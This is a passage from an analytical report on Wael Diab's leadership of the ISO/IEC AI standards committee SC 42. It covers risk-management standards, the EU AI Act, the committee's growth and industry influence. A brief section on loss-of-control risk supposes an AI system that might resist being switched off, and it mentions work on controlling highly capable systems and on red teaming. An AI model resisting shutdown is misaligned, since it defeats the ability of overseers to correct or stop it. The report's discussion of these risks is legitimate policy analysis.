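Diab's argument about risk starts from the fact that AI learns. On the 2024 slides he wrote that AI has a great deal in common with traditional IT, but that learning leads to "predictive outcomes". A payroll program applies rules that someone wrote down, so a tester can compare each result with the rule. A model that reads X-rays learns its own rule from examples and will get some new cases wrong, even if its developers built it as they intended. If it were right 98 per cent of the time, for example, it would make about 200 mistakes in 10,000 scans. The hospital has to ask how serious those mistakes are and whether a doctor will catch them. Diab argued that other technologies with uncertain outcomes already use a risk-based approach, so AI can borrow their methods.

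SC 42 has projects for the two main ways that industries manage risk. The first focuses on the organisation, and its general standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". SC 42 had approved a project to adapt ISO 31000 to AI by March 2019, and published it as ISO/IEC 23894 in 2023. A bank that follows this standard would ask how AI might affect the bank's aims, who is responsible for each risk and what to do about it. Harm to outsiders counts if the bank makes avoiding it one of its aims. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, helps to fill that gap with guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society.

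The other method comes from product safety, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. SC 42 worked with the IEC committee for functional safety, the field concerned with the parts of a machine that keep it from hurting people. Their report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), covers three situations. AI may be part of the safety function, such as a camera system that stops a robot when someone comes too close. Conventional equipment, such as a switch that cuts the power when a gate opens, may keep an AI-controlled machine safe. Engineers may also use AI to design the safety function.

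The report is the basis for a series in three parts, ISO/IEC 22440, which will contain requirements, guidance and examples. The 2025 plan expected to send drafts to members within a year and publish the series within three. (Diab's 2024 slide on risk gives 23282 as the number of a product safety project. That is a standard for evaluating language processing, and he probably meant 22440.)

Both methods work best when people can describe the failure in advance. An engineer can list the ways a robot arm might hit someone and calculate how often a sensor fails. It is harder to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, or to specify a safe state for a system that might resist being switched off.

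### Severe and loss-of-control risks

Diab doesn't appear to have published a view on whether people could lose control of advanced AI. The nearest thing is a slide he used in 2019 and 2024 that lists "the singularity" among common ethical and societal issues, beside privacy, bias and job displacement. The term usually refers to a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. Diab credited the list to the consulting company Accenture, so it is weak evidence of his own priorities. The 2024 slides don't connect any project to that item.

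The 2025 plan lists a "potential AGI related topic" at "5 years+", or 2030 at the earliest. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The entry comes from the working group on computational approaches, which writes about methods and performance, so the topic may have nothing to do with safety. Diab designed the template for these roadmaps, but the groups filled them in, and the entry is only a brief item in a list of examples, so it isn't a forecast by him or the committee.

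Researchers have treated the subject as more urgent. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has sections on assessing loss-of-control risk and on controlling highly capable systems. But it sets priorities for research, and a standards committee usually waits until experts agree on a method. SC 42 also moves more slowly than the technology. It published its basic AI vocabulary and its machine learning framework in 2022, and by February 2024 it was amending both to include generative AI.

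Some of the committee's newer work does relate to severe risks. The 2025 plan lists new projects on reporting AI incidents and on the risks of generative AI. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), a notice for a May 2026 talk, describes Gealy, who works at SaferAI, as editor of an SC 42 project on benchmarking and red teaming large language models. Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Gealy also edits a preliminary item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. This item may never become a standard, because at the preliminary stage a committee explores a subject before deciding whether to start one.

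## The case made to governments and companies, 2022 to 2026

SC 42's standards are voluntary, so they have an effect only if governments refer to them or companies adopt them. Since 2022, Diab has been trying to persuade both to do so.

### The argument to regulators and companies

In December 2022, while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, ANSI asked Diab whether SC 42 had considered the rules that governments were planning. He answered that its horizontal standards, and the management system standard it was writing, "will help ensure that regulatory requirements are addressed". He said governments could also draw on the committee's work in writing their own guidance. He added that standards covering many countries and industries reduce fragmentation, which lowers the cost of building AI systems and of checking that they meet requirements.

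Diab's best example of broad agreement was the AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. Thirty-five countries voted on the draft, and regulators, ethicists and lawyers worked on it alongside engineers. But countries can agree on vocabulary more easily than on the ethical questions behind many AI rules.

He was more specific in his slides for ETSI, *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach* (Diab, 2024), which describe the work on trustworthiness as "key" for regulation and give the AI Act as the example.

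With companies, Diab talks more about confidence. AIQURIS's *Scaling AI With Global Standards* introduces a podcast in which he discussed why most AI trials never reach everyday use and how ISO/IEC 42001 can give managers and users the confidence to go further. The page is undated but probably from 2025 or later, because it mentions more than 70 countries in SC 42. It is the host's summary rather than a transcript, and AIQURIS sells help with AI risk and adoption.

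The argument makes sense for some trials. A bank might test a chatbot and then shelve it because no manager will take responsibility for it. A management system would at least settle who decides. Other trials fail because the system makes too many mistakes or costs more than it saves, and a certificate does little to fix either problem.

Diab's slides and the plans of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 also cite IDC forecasts to show how fast AI is spreading. His February 2024 slides gave a figure of $500 billion for 2024. Seven months later, the committee's plan gave the same figure for 2027, as spending on "AI solutions". The 2025 plan gives $632 billion for 2028, this time including infrastructure and related services. The definitions probably changed between forecasts, so the figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

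### Workshops, liaisons and summits

SC 42's twice-yearly workshops began in May 2022 and are free to attend. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 24 and 25 May* lists three sessions, timed for different parts of the world. Diab opened all three and was one of five moderators. Elham Tabassi of NIST, the American government's standards and measurement institute, spoke about its AI Risk Management Framework, and a UNESCO official presented that organisation's recommendation on AI ethics. Liz Coll, a consumer policy specialist, asked whether standards can deliver consumer trust. An IBM executive spoke about how standards support regulation.

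Certification became a regular subject at the workshops. The June 2023 programme in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions* included a talk on standards for "certifiable AI systems". The sixth workshop, planned for December 2024, had talks on certification and a panel on AI safety and testing, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. By then each workshop drew about 800 registrations. The series may not last in its present form, because in September 2025 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reported that it was unclear whether ISO, IEC or both would produce it.

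Liaisons give policy bodies a more permanent link to the committee. In June 2026, ISO listed 26 outside organisations in liaison with the whole committee, including the European Commission, the OECD, UNESCO and the World Trade Organization. Three more, including the European Parliament, take part in individual working groups. Through this arrangement, the OECD proposed a project that SC 42 took on. In its plans, the committee also reports outreach to the G7, the Council of Europe and APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, but does not describe the results.

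In December 2025, Diab spoke in Seoul at the International AI Standards Summit, organised by ISO, IEC and ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Tatjana Bojanić, acting head of the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, described his talk in the institute's *AI in the Service of Society Through International Standards*. By her account, he explained how AI standards can serve both as guidance and as a basis for certification, and presented ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of acting in good time. Speakers from TÜV, the German testing and certification group, put more weight on testing AI in the setting where people will use it.

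The summit was smaller than its organisers had expected. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), issued on the opening day, forecast more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) counted about 270 participants from 49 countries.

Diab also gave a keynote in Singapore on 21 April 2026, during the week of SC 42's plenary meeting. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* summarises it together with two other keynotes, on subjects such as testing methods and transparency, so readers cannot tell which points were his.

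### How much the committee has grown

Diab often cites the committee's growth as a sign of demand. The first row of the table below comes from his ANSI interview, the second from his ETSI slides, and the last two from the committee's business plans.

| Date | National bodies | P-members | Published documents | Active projects | Liaisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 52 | not given | not given | not given | over 50 |
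| February 2024 | 64 | 39 | 25 | 35 | over 60 |
| September 2024 | 65 | 40 or 45 | 32 | 44 | over 70 |
| September 2025 | 75 | 49 | 40 | 61 | over 85 |

The 2024 plan gives 40 P-members in one place and 45 in another. Forty is probably right, because adding the 25 O-members gives the stated total of 65. The 2025 count of 61 active projects is harder to explain, because it equals the previous year's 44 plus the 17 new ones, although the committee published eight documents in between. Either other projects were added, such as revisions of older standards, or the count still includes the finished ones.

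The number of people doing the work seems to have grown much less. Both plans give "800+" experts and about 250 participants at plenary meetings, and Diab had already reported more than 250 delegates in February 2024. Many members also don't attend the plenaries. In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), Enterprise Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies at the April 2026 plenary, about half of the 75 that belonged the previous September.

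Of the 85 or more liaisons in 2025, only 26 were with outside organisations, and most of the others were with ISO and IEC committees.

More importantly, none of these columns measures whether anyone uses the standards, or whether AI systems are better because of them.

### Why Europe writes its own standards

The AI Act is the clearest test of what Diab told regulators. It sets broad requirements for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring or law enforcement, and leaves much of the technical detail to European harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can cite such a standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity", so an authority has to prove that the company has broken the rules. An international standard gives that protection only if Europe adopts it and the Commission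 cites it.

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, does the drafting. The Commission prefers to use international standards where they fit, and CEN's agreement with ISO lets Europe adopt them in full. But the Commission decided that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new standard.

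Seven researchers explained the mismatch in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. The brief gives their views, not an official position. Their main objection was that international standards tend to protect the aims of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

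The researchers also wanted standards that cover products as well as organisations and that set firm requirements. A document containing only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity. Even ISO/IEC 42005, the later SC 42 standard on assessing AI's effects on people, has this problem because it offers guidance. The researchers added that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI.

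They did think that a new European standard could refer to some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, and that SC 42's planned transparency taxonomy might be a solid foundation. SC 42 and JTC 21 also cooperate on individual projects, and SC 42's 2025 plan includes a joint ballot on the functional safety series, ISO/IEC 22440.

Writing separate standards has taken Europe longer than planned. The deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft that had passed public enquiry could skip its final vote, with any remaining comments held over for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. The EU also postponed the Act's high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026),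 which made the change, names late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

The new quality management standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard took effect on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. It covers only one of the ten areas where the Commission requested standards. A 2026 information sheet on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still lists the risk management standard as a draft.

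A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore has some of the procedures it needs for Europe, but not the legal presumption. Diab's claim that SC 42's standards would "help" regulators holds up in that limited sense. His claim about fragmentation is less well supported, because a company that sells high-risk AI in Europe and elsewhere may now want to follow two management standards. SC 42's 2025 plan lists its difficulties over the agreements with CEN and CENELEC among the previous year's resolved challenges, but describes the resolution as continued cooperation and further discussions.

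The problem extends beyond Europe. In July 2025, ITU and its partners launched a database of more than 700 AI standards and technical reports. SC 42's 40 documents would make up less than 6 per cent of it. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025) reports that the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said at the launch that the number of standards often confuses governments and industries. He also called the usual cycle for developing them "not fit for purpose" for AI.

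### The use of ISO/IEC 42001

Some governments have built on ISO/IEC 42001. Singapore runs an accreditation programme for it, according to VietnamPlus' *Singapore pioneers standardisation of generative AI testing*. SC 42's 2025 plan refers to a published comparison between the standard and AI Verify, Singapore's AI testing framework. The committee has been planning implementation guidance and a handbook for small businesses, which suggests some organisations find the standard hard to apply without help.

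It is harder to show that certification changes what companies do. At the June 2024 workshop, Kimberly Lucy of Microsoft presented testimonials from users around the world, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's programme, and spoke on the standard's benefits again at the sixth workshop. Testimonials can show how a company used the standard, but organisers rarely invite companies that gave up on it. Companies that already manage AI well are also likely to seek certification first, so any difference between certified and uncertified companies could predate the audit. A better test would follow similar companies before and after certification and count, for example, how many faults each found before release.

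### Who takes part

Critics often say that industry dominates AI standards committees, largely because taking part is expensive. ISO and IEC don't pay the experts who write their standards, so employers usually cover their time and travel. A large technology company can assign staff to the work full time. A consumer group with two people working on technology could not follow 61 projects, even though SC 42 lets participants attend its plenary meetings online.

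Public money makes up some of the difference. The Commission's FAQ describes a fellowship programme that has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts. That averages about €7,800 each, which might pay for travel but not for a member of staff. The JTC 21 committee's task group on inclusiveness reviews the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which also covers SC 42.

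Industry helps train newcomers to the committee. ANSI's *Broad-Based Foundational Training Workshop on International AI Standardization* (2026) describes a three-day course in Singapore for East Asia and the Pacific, held the week before the April plenary. Staff from Microsoft and Google taught the sessions on taking part in SC 42 and on involving many kinds of stakeholder. The Google trainer was also vice-chair of the American delegation to SC 42. They know the process well, which is a good reason to invite them, but new national bodies therefore learn how the committee works from two of the companies with most at stake.

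SC 42's lists of officers don't show how much influence industry has, because they leave out employers. David Filip, who convenes the working group on trustworthiness for Ireland, appeared at the April 2026 event as a senior director at Huawei's Irish research centre. It is unclear when he joined the company, but his role as Ireland's convenor is weaker evidence that he is independent of Huawei than it seems.

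Diab responds to such concerns by saying that SC 42 attracts a much wider range of people than older IT committees did. He told ANSI that its participants went beyond the usual engineers and marketing staff, and the committee reports that a third of its member countries are developing nations. Its liaisons include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. SC 42 does differ from the Ethernet working group in this respect, but liaisons cannot vote, and a developing country can send an engineer from a large company just as the United States can.

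The committee has accepted part of the criticism. In 2024 it listed involving more consumer and societal groups as a challenge. A year later it cited the OECD's project and a work plan with the World Economic Forum as progress. The OECD represents governments and the Forum draws much of its funding from companies, so neither does much to bring in consumers. MLex reported that officials at the April 2026 plenary were still calling for wider participation, especially from emerging economies.

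Who takes part can affect what a standard protects. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* criticises AI standards that refer companies to "applicable legal requirements" instead of international human rights norms, because people in countries with weak laws get weaker protection. The initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, also objects to standards that replace human rights with words such as "ethics" or "trust". ISO, IEC and ITU promised in their Seoul statement to "deepen the understanding" of how standards and human rights affect each other, but this doesn't require a committee such as SC 42 to change a text.

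### The 2023 award and Diab's current term

ISO gave SC 42 the Lawrence D. Eicher Leadership Award in September 2023. According to the committee's plans, the award recognised its leadership, management and outreach. The award shows that ISO thought the committee was well run, but it isn't evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 works, because that standard was published three months later.

An older copy of the committee's ISO web page lists Diab as chair until the end of 2024, and the June 2026 copy until the end of 2027. Those dates would fit the nine-year limit if it ran from January 2019 rather than from the ratification in May 2018. In that case, ANSI will have to nominate someone else to take over in 2028.
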